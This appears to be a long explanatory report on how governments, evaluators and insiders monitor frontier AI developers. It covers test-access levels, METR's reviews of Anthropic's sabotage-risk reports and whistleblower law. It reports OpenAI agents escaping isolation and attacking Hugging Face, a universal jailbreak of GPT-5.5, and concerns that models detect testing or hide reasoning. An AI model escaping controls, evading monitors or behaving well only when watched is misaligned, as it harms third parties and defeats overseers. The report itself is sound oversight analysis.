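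A few weeks later Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it first. People familiar with the decision told the Financial Times that it had caused concern in the British government and at AISI. The Cabinet Office replied only that AISI continued to work closely with Anthropic and other companies.

Anthropic says it is working to expand access to Mythos 5.1, but for now offers it only to selected American organisations because the model can do sensitive research in cybersecurity and biology that people could misuse. That reason doesn't explain much about AISI, which was able to test Mythos 5 even though Anthropic had also restricted that model to selected American organisations, after a review by the US government. Anthropic had paused some outside cyber evaluations after the episode with the open-source project, and the pause may have played a part, but this is a guess.

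The refusal left a gap in the evidence. Anthropic's own simulations found severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs with Mythos 5.1, against roughly 80% with Mythos 5. This would be a large improvement, though the company warns that the test doesn't predict real-world behaviour. AISI had caught the older model misbehaving and was well placed to check whether the new one was better, but it had no right to do so. Two days after Ticong's article appeared, Amodei promised to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic, so the company was not opposed to outside scrutiny, but it was choosing who would do it.

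### Voluntary or compulsory review in Washington

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 keeps American testing voluntary. On 10 November, Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act. It would require developers to submit their models to the National Security Agency (NSA), the intelligence agency that specialises in codes and computer networks. MeriTalk describes both the order and the bill.

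| | Executive order of 2 June 2026 | American AI Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Voluntary | Compulsory for covered models |
| Reviewer | The federal government, under a framework that agencies develop | The NSA |
| Timing | Before the developer shares the model with other trusted partners | Before first release, and before deployment after a substantial modification |
| Length | Up to 30 days | 30 days, with a possible extension of 30 more |
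| What the developer provides | Access to the model | Access to the model and information about training, safety tests and deployment plans |
| Power over release | None; the order rules out compulsory licences and permits | Release generally depends on following the NSA's recommendations |
| Status | In force | Before two House committees |

Thirty days is about 21 working days, roughly the minimum in the evaluators' own standard and far more than the four SecureBio got with Astra. But if the NSA missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. This protects companies from delays by the agency, but it also means that an overworked NSA would let models through unreviewed.

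The bill is also narrower than its name suggests. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It wouldn't have to check whether a model deceives its developer or disables monitoring. The review would only have to happen before release, so a developer could use a new model internally for months without one. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so a review at release would have come too late to prevent the attack.

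The FRONTIER Act, whose audit duties apply to large developers, would fill part of this gap. It would let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The law firm expects the incoming Democratic majorities to press for AI safety legislation, but thinks divided government makes the result uncertain. Neither bill has become law, so the United States scheme remains voluntary for now.

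### Staff and secrecy

Critics doubt that governments have the staff for this work. The AI Office employs around 125 people, according to The New Indian Express, and Benifei says this is nowhere near enough. Some months earlier, Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* put the total at 140, with 40 working on AI safety. The Commission announced 38 more staff in July. The 40 safety staff far outnumber the six METR employees at Anthropic, but they have to cover every developer that offers an advanced model in the EU.

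The Commission can appoint outside experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, but when judging their independence it must consider any contracts they have had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. METR and Apollo Research have both worked with major developers in that time. The rule doesn't automatically exclude them, but the evaluators with the most experience of frontier models will often be the hardest to appoint. Members of the scientific panel, most of whom are academics, are easier to appoint, though probably few of them have seen how a frontier developer works from the inside.

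Legal powers can partly make up for a lack of staff. If a company has to explain its own safeguards and risks a fine for leaving something out, the regulator doesn't have to discover everything itself, but it still needs people who can recognise a bad explanation. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* suggests that the AI Office has such people, under a heading that credits it with having done its homework. Mätzler is a lawyer who represents developers in the EU, and his only obvious reason to flatter the regulator in public is that he will have to deal with it again.

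The secrecy of state monitoring is harder to excuse. The Commission's spokesman said the AI Act had already forced companies to hand over information, but declined to give details. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, didn't name the developers that received the safety requests, and the public learned of the OpenAI and Anthropic cases largely from journalists with anonymous sources. According to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*, the panel held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping control, but its members have signed declarations of confidentiality. An NSA review would probably be even more secret.

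There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. A company will resist giving its source code to an agency that might leak it, and details of how a model helps with weapons shouldn't be public. The EU's rules also let the Commission make a company justify each claim of confidentiality and supply a version for disclosure, and the Commission can overrule the company if there is an overriding public interest. OpenAI's terms with Apollo Research give Apollo no such power. But the Commission decides when to use its powers, so outsiders have to trust it much as they have to trust METR.

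### Governments that want their own companies to win

A monitor that answers to politicians may reach the conclusions they want. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that after the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay a very big price. A formal case against OpenAI and Anthropic could bring more threats. The Commission might then settle for weak commitments to avoid a trade dispute and present them as a success.

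Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which joined other groups in urging the Commission to use its powers, told Soares that the first three to six months would set the tone for years. The Commission acted quickly, sending its first requests after three weeks. If it opens formal proceedings by the end of January, it will have done so just within the six months.

Governments also want to promote their own industries. Trump has made American dominance in AI one of his main causes, which gives American officials a reason to overlook faults at American developers. According to AP, the EU wants to build up its own technology companies as well as regulate the industry. It therefore has less reason to protect OpenAI, but if the Commission fined OpenAI and left Mistral alone, it would have trouble convincing Washington that it had judged both by the same standard. The NSA has a separate interest. It spies on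 foreign computer networks, so it might value a model's hacking ability as much as it fears it.

One government's control over models can also stop another government from monitoring them. After American export control orders, the EU had to wait months to test Anthropic's Mythos, and an EU official admitted to AFP that this could happen again. The Commission can keep a model out of the European market, but this wouldn't protect a European company from an agent that escaped from a test in California.

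Supporters of state monitoring can reply that political control is also a form of accountability. Voters can remove a government that protects a dangerous company, and a company can challenge the Commission's decisions in court. METR is accountable to neither voters nor a regulator. Rival governments may also partly correct each other's bias, since the EU may take a strong interest in a fault that the US government would prefer to ignore. This works only if both have access to the evidence, and the Mythos case suggests that they often don't.

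These problems are a good reason to keep monitors outside government even where the state has strong powers. The Midas Project or METR can study a company that officials would rather leave alone, and can publish without waiting for a formal decision. If the Commission drops its inquiry into OpenAI next year, people will want to know whether it found nothing serious or gave in to pressure from the US government. Much of the Commission's file will be confidential, but they could at least compare the decision with METR's study of OpenAI's largest training run and Apollo's reports on OpenAI's models.

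## The case for relying on insiders who speak up

The AI Office can demand a developer's records, but it has to know which records to ask for. Employees often know, because they see the tests that went badly and hear when a manager overrules someone. On this view, the most useful monitor is one that staff can talk to safely, whether a regulator, an evaluator or a charity.

Two OpenAI employees reportedly warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests, and the executives replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, takes this from a letter by 20 House Democrats, who were citing The New York Times. The account is several steps removed from its original source, but if it is right, people inside OpenAI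 had spotted the weakness while the company could still fix it.

### The right to warn

When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, putting at risk nearly $2 million of equity he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recount in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*.

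That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". The signatories argued that AI companies have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). They said that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from speaking. Whistleblower laws gave them little protection, because those laws mostly cover people who report illegal conduct, and many of the risks that worried the signatories were legal. The Star's *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks* (2024) says they wanted researchers to be able to raise concerns inside the company and in public without fear of retaliation.

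In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers said they had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, that the company's severance and nondisclosure agreements were illegally restrictive. Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024) reports that Chuck Grassley, a Republican senator, then took up the matter. In its *Letter to OpenAI* that same summer, Senator Schatz's office asked whether the company itself had the strict non-retaliation policies and whistleblower channels it required of its suppliers.

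### Handling an insider's report

Suppose an engineer tells a watchdog that a developer gave its staff a new model before finishing a test that its safety framework requires. The engineer should use a personal device, since an employer can usually read what passes through a work laptop. Encrypted messages that delete themselves protect the engineer if somebody later searches the phone, but they also delete the proof that the engineer shared nothing secret.

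Before sending any documents, the engineer needs a lawyer who doesn't work for the watchdog, because the watchdog wants the evidence and the engineer may be better off keeping it. In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects a person who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer or government official solely to report a suspected violation of the law. That protection doesn't cover sending the same file to a charity.

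The watchdog then has to find out whether the report is true. It can ask what the engineer saw personally and what they heard from colleagues. If it has the test log, it can compare the date of the test with the date staff got the model, and check both against the system card. Without documents, it can look for a second employee who isn't just repeating the same office rumour, taking care not to reveal what the first one said.

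Leaving out the engineer's name may not be enough to protect them. If only five people received the log, quoting it narrows the suspects to five. The watchdog may have to paraphrase the log or leave it out, which makes the finding less convincing.

The engineer and the watchdog also have to decide where to take the report. A newspaper can publish within days but can only ask for the complete log. A regulator can demand the log, though it may say nothing for months. The regulator is usually safer for the engineer because whistleblower laws mostly protect reports to officials.

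### What the law protects

| | Reports covered | Who can receive them | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic danger, or a breach of the law's own rules for frontier developers | The attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or certain colleagues | In force |
| EU AI Office's whistleblower tool | Inside knowledge about developers of general-purpose models, among others | The AI Office | Open |
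| New York attorney general's portal | Unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies | The attorney general | Open |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Substantial and specific danger to the public, security weaknesses, breaches of federal law | The government and the employer | Still a bill in November |

SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against staff who make a protected report and from using contracts to prevent such reports. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Sayidali and colleagues object that the law protects warnings about danger only if the risk is catastrophic, meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. But it also protects staff who report a breach of its rules, so an employee could tell the attorney general that a company was ignoring its published safety framework without having to show that a disaster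 might follow.

The law protects only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A researcher who trains models, or a recruiter who overhears something alarming, may not qualify.

The AI Office's tool is open to engineers, contractors and others with a professional connection to a developer. They can write in any EU language through a secure inbox and answer follow-up questions anonymously, according to Help Net Security. The follow-up questions matter because an anonymous tip is hard to check if nobody can question the sender. The AI Act also extends the EU's general ban on retaliation to people who report breaches of the act, though it is unclear how much this would help an engineer employed in San Francisco.

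New York's attorney general, Letitia James, has invited workers to file confidential complaints about AI companies. Mondaq reports that her office can already act under laws on data security and hacking, and will be able to enforce the RAISE Act once it takes effect. The complaint portal doesn't itself protect anyone from dismissal. But Sayidali and colleagues identify New York as an exception among the states, most of which protect only workers who report illegal conduct.

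No federal whistleblower law was written specifically for AI employees. In May 2025 Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would protect staff who reasonably believe they are reporting a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if the company has broken no law. In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. Grassley also tried in late September to pass the original bill in the Senate by unanimous consent, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Like the FRONTIER Act, the bill will lapse in early January if Congress doesn't pass it.

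Until Congress acts, an employee who warns about something dangerous but legal takes a considerable risk. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an OpenAI employee who foresaw the Hugging Face attack and told a government body. They conclude that it is unclear whether the law would have protected that person.

Telling a private evaluator is riskier still. SB 53 only protects disclosures to officials and people inside the company, and METR is neither. An Anthropic employee who confides in METR's team relies on the company's promise that staff may do so.

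### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on AI safety. Balesni and Korbak had led a 2025 paper, co-written by Wang, on why developers should preserve the ability to read models' chains of thought. The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times, *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

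In the summer, people at several AI companies were discussing new designs that would let a model reason for longer while writing down less of its reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs, and Balesni and others at OpenAI wrote a similar one. Balesni says he sent Greenblatt a copy without company secrets after OpenAI authorised him to discuss it.

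Korbak dealt with outsiders as part of his job as OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. METR had contracted Greenblatt to help analyse the logs, and Korbak says he talked to Greenblatt on OpenAI's internal messaging system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Korbak also complained internally that METR would get too little access. Mia Glaese, the vice president responsible for safety research, wanted to make sure outsiders couldn't see OpenAI's intellectual property.

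On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI started looking for a leak, and its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. They found that some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with him to delete messages automatically. About a week later, OpenAI called all three to simultaneous meetings and fired them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the firings to 1 October.

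OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In its 9 October statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it denies firing them for raising concerns and says the investigation found more than they had described. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, an NPR story, OpenAI said that they had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It also told the Journal that it hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the firings.

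All three fired researchers deny giving OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company. Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says the company told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations.

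Wang, by contrast, says OpenAI told her she was fired for repeatedly opening an executive's email. By her account, she had once needed access to the inbox for work and had asked the company to remove that access nearly a year earlier, but then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. OpenAI says it had no problem with the access itself, so its objection is unclear.

OpenAI and the three researchers agree that the company dismissed them after a leak investigation and that Signal messages played some part. They disagree about whether anyone mishandled secrets and whether OpenAI was punishing safety work. OpenAI hasn't published evidence of wrongdoing, and the researchers have only their own word to support their accounts of what managers told them. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to The Information. METR, which knows what Korbak told its investigators, declined to comment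 to NPR. It has since hired Greenblatt, so it is no longer a neutral witness.

The researchers' suspicion is understandable because all three had recently pushed OpenAI on safety, but the public evidence doesn't settle whether they are right. OpenAI also had an ordinary reason to question people who had discussed the same designs with its main suspect. According to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, Balesni himself has said that part of him hopes it was only a badly run investigation by paranoid people short of sleep.

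If a fired employee sues and a complaint protected by SB 53 contributed to the dismissal, the company has to show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the person anyway. The researchers' warnings to their own managers might count as protected complaints if they concerned a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Their conversations with METR and Greenblatt probably wouldn't count.

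Congress could also demand an explanation. The House Democrats asked Altman what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. They wanted answers by 13 November but, as the minority party, had little power to compel them. Democrats won majorities in both houses in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), so their committees will be able to issue subpoenas from January.

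In a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees, the researchers asked the company to keep its promise on embedded evaluators, keep its models' reasoning readable and support open discussion with outside safety researchers. They also asked for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety groups. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with their recommendations. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi points out that the company would have said so whether or not it meant it, and that a better test is whether it produces the rules the researchers asked for.

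Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to drop METR, but OpenAI named METR as one of its first assessors in November. Still, the agreements don't make it much easier for staff to speak up because, according to thezvi, Apollo Research is limited in how it can use what employees say.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, resigned publicly on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. In a post that Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* reproduces in Turkish, he accused both companies of gambling with people's lives by racing to build AI that improves itself. According to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic,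 replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet.

METR's report on the Hugging Face attack had shaken Coxon, who resigned days after it was published. So an outside investigation may have helped prompt an insider to speak, as well as the other way round.

Coxon didn't expose any particular wrongdoing, though newspapers called him a whistleblower. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* reports that he told Axios he hadn't personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of rivals. He found the company's safety efforts sincere but no longer believed that any company could build such systems responsibly without government action or a coordinated slowdown, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek account of a Wall Street Journal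 report. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he said in the interview with Mills (2026), in *Scoop*.

Coxon seems to have repeated the warning in later testimony, judging by the title of a video that accompanies CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). An informed judgement like his can help legislators decide whether the industry needs new rules. But it is much less useful to a regulator than a test log, because it doesn't identify a broken rule or a record to request.

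### How far to trust an insider

Many employees are willing to give general warnings. After the Hugging Face attack, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for slower development of the most advanced systems. Wang, who signed it, guessed that this was 8% to 10% of these companies' staff. Fewer employees disclose specific failures, although doing so is more useful to a monitor, because it is also more dangerous for them.

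Even a well-placed insider sees only part of a company. A pre-training researcher like Coxon may know how fast models are improving without knowing who approved a release or what the security team found. Monitors therefore need insiders from several teams, and should ask each what they saw firsthand.

Some insiders also have a grievance. Early in 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive who had opposed its plans for AI erotica in ChatGPT. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO. An outsider can't tell from these statements who is right. But a resentful employee can hand over a genuine document, so a monitor that verifies the document has less need to judge the employee's motives.

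Share ownership can bias an insider in either direction. Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested, so he had no stake in its success. He still holds OpenAI equity and could in theory profit if Anthropic suffered, but he criticised OpenAI in the same post. A more common problem is probably that employees with valuable shares keep quiet.

The dismissals may have made this silence worse. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. He has an interest in saying so, and nobody has published a survey to confirm it. But the fear would be reasonable even if OpenAI had good grounds for firing all three, because other employees don't know what those grounds were and can't be sure of avoiding the same mistake.

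Trade secrets are the hardest limit to remove, because the secret may be the safety problem. An employee who thinks a new design will hide a model's reasoning can't properly explain the danger without describing the design. Anthropic tells its staff not to share model architectures with METR, and OpenAI searched for a leak after a news story about Astra's architecture. Both companies legitimately fear competitors, but a regulator with legal powers and a duty of confidentiality could hear such a report without exposing the design to them. This is one reason for insiders to take this kind of concern to a government instead of an evaluator.

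## What an outside observer can and cannot verify

How much an outsider can verify depends partly on who holds the evidence. For example, an outsider cannot tell from a company's website whether its monitoring systems were running last week.

Some claims are also easier to refute than to confirm. If a developer claims that its model never helps with a certain kind of attack, an observer can refute the claim with one conversation in which the model does help, but can't confirm it even with a thousand refusals, because the next request might succeed. Most safety claims are like this, since a developer usually wants to show that something bad hasn't happened or can't happen.

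### What each kind of access can settle

Outside observers can use public documents to check what a company promised and when it changed the wording, but not whether a test went as the company describes. For example, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covers an unreleased model it calls Model 2. thezvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of its ability to substitute for Anthropic's researchers, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this, but readers can't run Model 2, so they have to take the score on trust.

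Anyone who can send requests to a released model can test some claims directly. A tester who gets dangerous help from the model has refuted the claim that its safeguards prevent this, but failing to get such help shows much less. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the safeguards on a public version can hide what the model can do, and that request limits may leave the tester with too few results for statistical significance.

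Models with public weights are an exception, because testers can run them on their own computers without asking anyone. METR lists its evaluations of DeepSeek models and Alibaba's Qwen models as done without company involvement.

Before release, outside evaluators usually get "black-box" access, which means they can send requests and read the answers, sometimes along with the chain of thought, but can't look inside the model. They learn more if the developer also provides a version without the usual training to refuse and lets them switch off the safety filters. They can then distinguish a model that refuses to explain a dangerous procedure from one that can't. Testing can confirm that a model has a dangerous ability but not that it lacks one, because evaluators can try only a tiny fraction of possible requests, and a different way of asking might have worked.

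"Grey-box" access, which exposes part of a model's internals, lets evaluators learn more from fewer attempts. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries. An evaluator who can only read answers would need about 30,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it. If the developer reveals the probability the model assigns to each possible next word, the evaluator can calculate how likely that answer is without waiting for it to appear. Grey-box access can also let evaluators train the model further on their own data, which gives a more reliable upper limit on what it could do.

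"White-box" access lets an evaluator examine all the calculations inside a model. It is particularly useful for finding a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a specific trigger sets off. Charnock and colleagues think backdoors are very hard to detect by sending the model requests, even for an evaluator who has the whole training dataset. But when they wrote in January 2026, no outside evaluator had piloted white-box access on a model with private weights, so the evidence for its value comes from open models.

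If a developer says it removed dangerous biology material from its training data, an evaluator who can search the data can check. The search won't show how much the model learned from whatever the filters missed. Measuring that requires testing the model.

Even full access to a model and its data does not show what the company's staff did. Evaluators need internal logs and interviews to find out whether staff ran a required test before using a model, or how often AI agents misbehaved during their work. Logs that show no problems are reassuring only if they are complete and genuine. Interviews help mainly by revealing which logs exist and what they leave out.

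Charnock and colleagues combine the types of access into three levels that describe what an evaluator gets to see. Brundage and colleagues' proposed assurance levels instead grade how much confidence an audit supports.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Black-box, with chain of thought, checkpoints and versions without refusals or filters | Adds word probabilities and further training on the evaluator's data | Adds a full view of the model's internal calculations |
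| Information | Topics covered in the training data, a list of safeguards, the developer's assertions about its own tests | Adds a detailed description of how the developer ran its tests | Adds the detailed make-up of the training data and full internal test reports |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| When it might suit | A minor update or a low-risk model | A significant jump in ability | A step change in ability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

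The levels are an attempt to interpret the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Developers who sign the code agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the word isn't defined. Charnock and colleagues believe AL1 is the minimum the code requires and that developers could offer AL2 today. They argue that companies have already provided most of what AL2 involves, including further training on custom data and word probabilities. This is encouraging, but several of their examples date from 2022 and 2023, when the models were weaker and less worth stealing.

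The paper is less convincing about time. It gives AL1 evaluators at least 20 business days, yet says they won't have enough time to design their own tests. Elsewhere, it says that 20 days makes such tests possible.

A developer's assertions about its own tests are weak evidence. In one 2025 evaluation, OpenAI attested to METR that the company's internal results didn't contradict METR's findings. An evaluator can't check such a statement without seeing the results, but the statement commits the company to a specific claim that an employee or a later auditor could show to be false.

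Deeper access makes it easier for an evaluator to leak or reconstruct a company's secrets. The probabilities a model assigns to words can be enough to work out parts of its architecture, which Anthropic withholds even from METR's embedded team. Charnock and colleagues suggest keeping the model on the developer's own servers or having evaluators work on site, and note that other industries routinely protect secrets during inspections. These precautions would reduce the risk but take staff time that a company may not want to spare just before a launch.

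### The safeguards AISI couldn't retest

A test result can go out of date when the developer changes its safeguards. This happened with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2026, before the model was released. Britain's AISI found that the model was the most capable in the world on individual cybersecurity tasks. It could also complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which AISI estimated would take an expert 20 hours. OpenAI still released a version to the general public, relying on safeguards to refuse dangerous requests from users the company hadn't vetted.

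After six hours of expert effort, AISI found a universal jailbreak, a method of getting round those safeguards that works across many requests. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem and that its own external testing campaigns had confirmed that the final configuration blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks. But AISI couldn't run the tests it needed to verify that configuration.

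AISI had therefore shown that a determined expert could get past the safeguards it tested, but not whether one could get past the safeguards OpenAI released. OpenAI's statement doesn't settle this, because a fix that blocks every known jailbreak may not block the next one, and OpenAI presumably didn't know about AISI's jailbreak until AISI found it. Transformer concludes that the public had only OpenAI's word to rely on. This is slightly unfair, since OpenAI had hired outside testers, but the public learned of their results from OpenAI.

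The final check needn't have taken long. If experts broke the first version in six hours, a few days of failed attempts to break the final version would have been useful evidence, although not proof.

Many evaluators get too little time even with the version they do test. In 2025, outside evaluators had about a week with each of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues say that in one to three weeks evaluators can often find only obvious weaknesses, because they can't build new tests or rerun the ones that failed. But a longer test has to start earlier, and the developer may change the model significantly in the meantime. A sensible compromise would be to test an early version at length and reserve several days for the final one. If the developer told the evaluators what had changed, they could concentrate on that in the final days.

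### Three reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report was the first of three in which it examined the company's arguments instead of testing its models.

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) argued that the company's Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic described the exercise as practice for obligations it might take on in future. The company considered nine ways a catastrophe might begin, such as a model corrupting the training data of its successors. It based its conclusion on three general claims about Opus 4: the model was unreliable at very complex tasks, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

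For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read the unredacted report, a critique by Anthropic's own stress-testing team and sample data from earlier tests of the model's behaviour. It interviewed key employees and asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of facts on which its judgement would depend. It also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents behind it. METR could not publish Anthropic's answers to the checklist.

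The review process improved the report. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version listed three significant and nine minor, partly because Anthropic had addressed some of METR's points. METR said its questions also helped Anthropic notice internal miscommunications about how its training methods might make chains of thought harder to monitor.

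METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low but disagreed mainly about how much a chain of thought reveals. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 couldn't hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that a model might not need to write anything down to act on a simple harmful aim, so people who read its reasoning could find nothing wrong even while the aim affected its behavior. METR thought this unlikely for Opus 4, partly because the model's abilities were limited, but that reason becomes weaker as models become more capable.

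METR also acknowledged that it had to assume many of Anthropic's answers were in good faith, and that its current practices would not be robust to a developer trying to game the review. The review could therefore find gaps in the company's argument if its answers were honest, but it couldn't verify that they were.

In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR again had non-public evidence, including five passages cut from the public version, according to its full review of the February draft. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions about specific parts of the report during the review, according to METR's review of the March draft.

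METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible, though it thought several supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments. It was most worried about evaluation awareness. If Opus 4.6 could detect when Anthropic was testing it, good results might show only that it behaves well in tests. Apollo Research had raised a similar concern about the low rates of deception it measured in Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR also noticed some minor misbehaviour by Opus 4.6 that Anthropic's assessment had missed, and suspected there might be more.

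METR added that it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. This is sensible, but it means part of the evidence for the model's safety came from releasing it. The same review before launch would have supported a weaker conclusion, and outsiders might never get this kind of evidence about a model that the company only used internally.

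The third review, in May 2026, was the most critical. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. It relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR (2026) concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and the framing could affect the answers. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Earlier METR research had shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

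If METR had relied only on Anthropic's evidence, it would probably have disagreed with the company's conclusion. It agreed only because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field. A reader who knew only that METR agreed would have missed most of what the review found.

Outside reviewers are good at exposing bad arguments, because they can judge whether a survey supports a conclusion without trusting the company that ran it. They are much less able to confirm the facts an argument depends on, which requires the original records and some way of knowing that nobody has left out unfavorable ones.

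### Fifty violations in a million transcripts

Suppose a developer has a million transcripts of its agents' work, and in 50 of them an agent breaks a safety rule. A monitor draws 10,000 transcripts at random, or 1% of them. Each of the 50 has a 99% chance of being left out of the sample, so the chance that the monitor finds no violations is about 0.99^50, or 61%.

A clean sample still lets the monitor say with 95% confidence that there were fewer than about 300 violations, because if there had been 300, the chance of missing them all would have been only about 5%. The monitor would need to draw about 58,000 transcripts to have only a 5% chance of missing all 50 violations.

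This assumes that whoever reads the transcripts recognises every violation. If the reader, whether a person or an AI model, spots only half of them, the chance of finding none of the 50 rises from 61% to about 78%. A monitor should therefore report both the sample size and how well the reader performs on transcripts with known violations.

If the company picks the 10,000 transcripts, none of these figures holds, because the calculation requires every transcript to have the same chance of selection. The company might leave out the embarrassing ones, or an honest engineer might export those that were easiest to find. A bigger sample doesn't solve the problem, because a company could hand over 900,000 transcripts and still withhold the 50 that matter.

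The monitor therefore needs to draw the sample, or at least check how the company drew it. A targeted search for signs of trouble can find more violations than a random sample of the same size, but the monitor has to find out how much the search misses.

### Inside the Hugging Face investigation

OpenAI's agents bypassed the controls meant to isolate them from the internet, then attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and says the models were running with reduced safeguards.

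Hugging Face could see that intruders were in its systems, but only OpenAI had the transcripts of what the agents wrote as they decided to attack. OpenAI let Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR examine those transcripts with Ryan Greenblatt. They published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on 26 August 2026.

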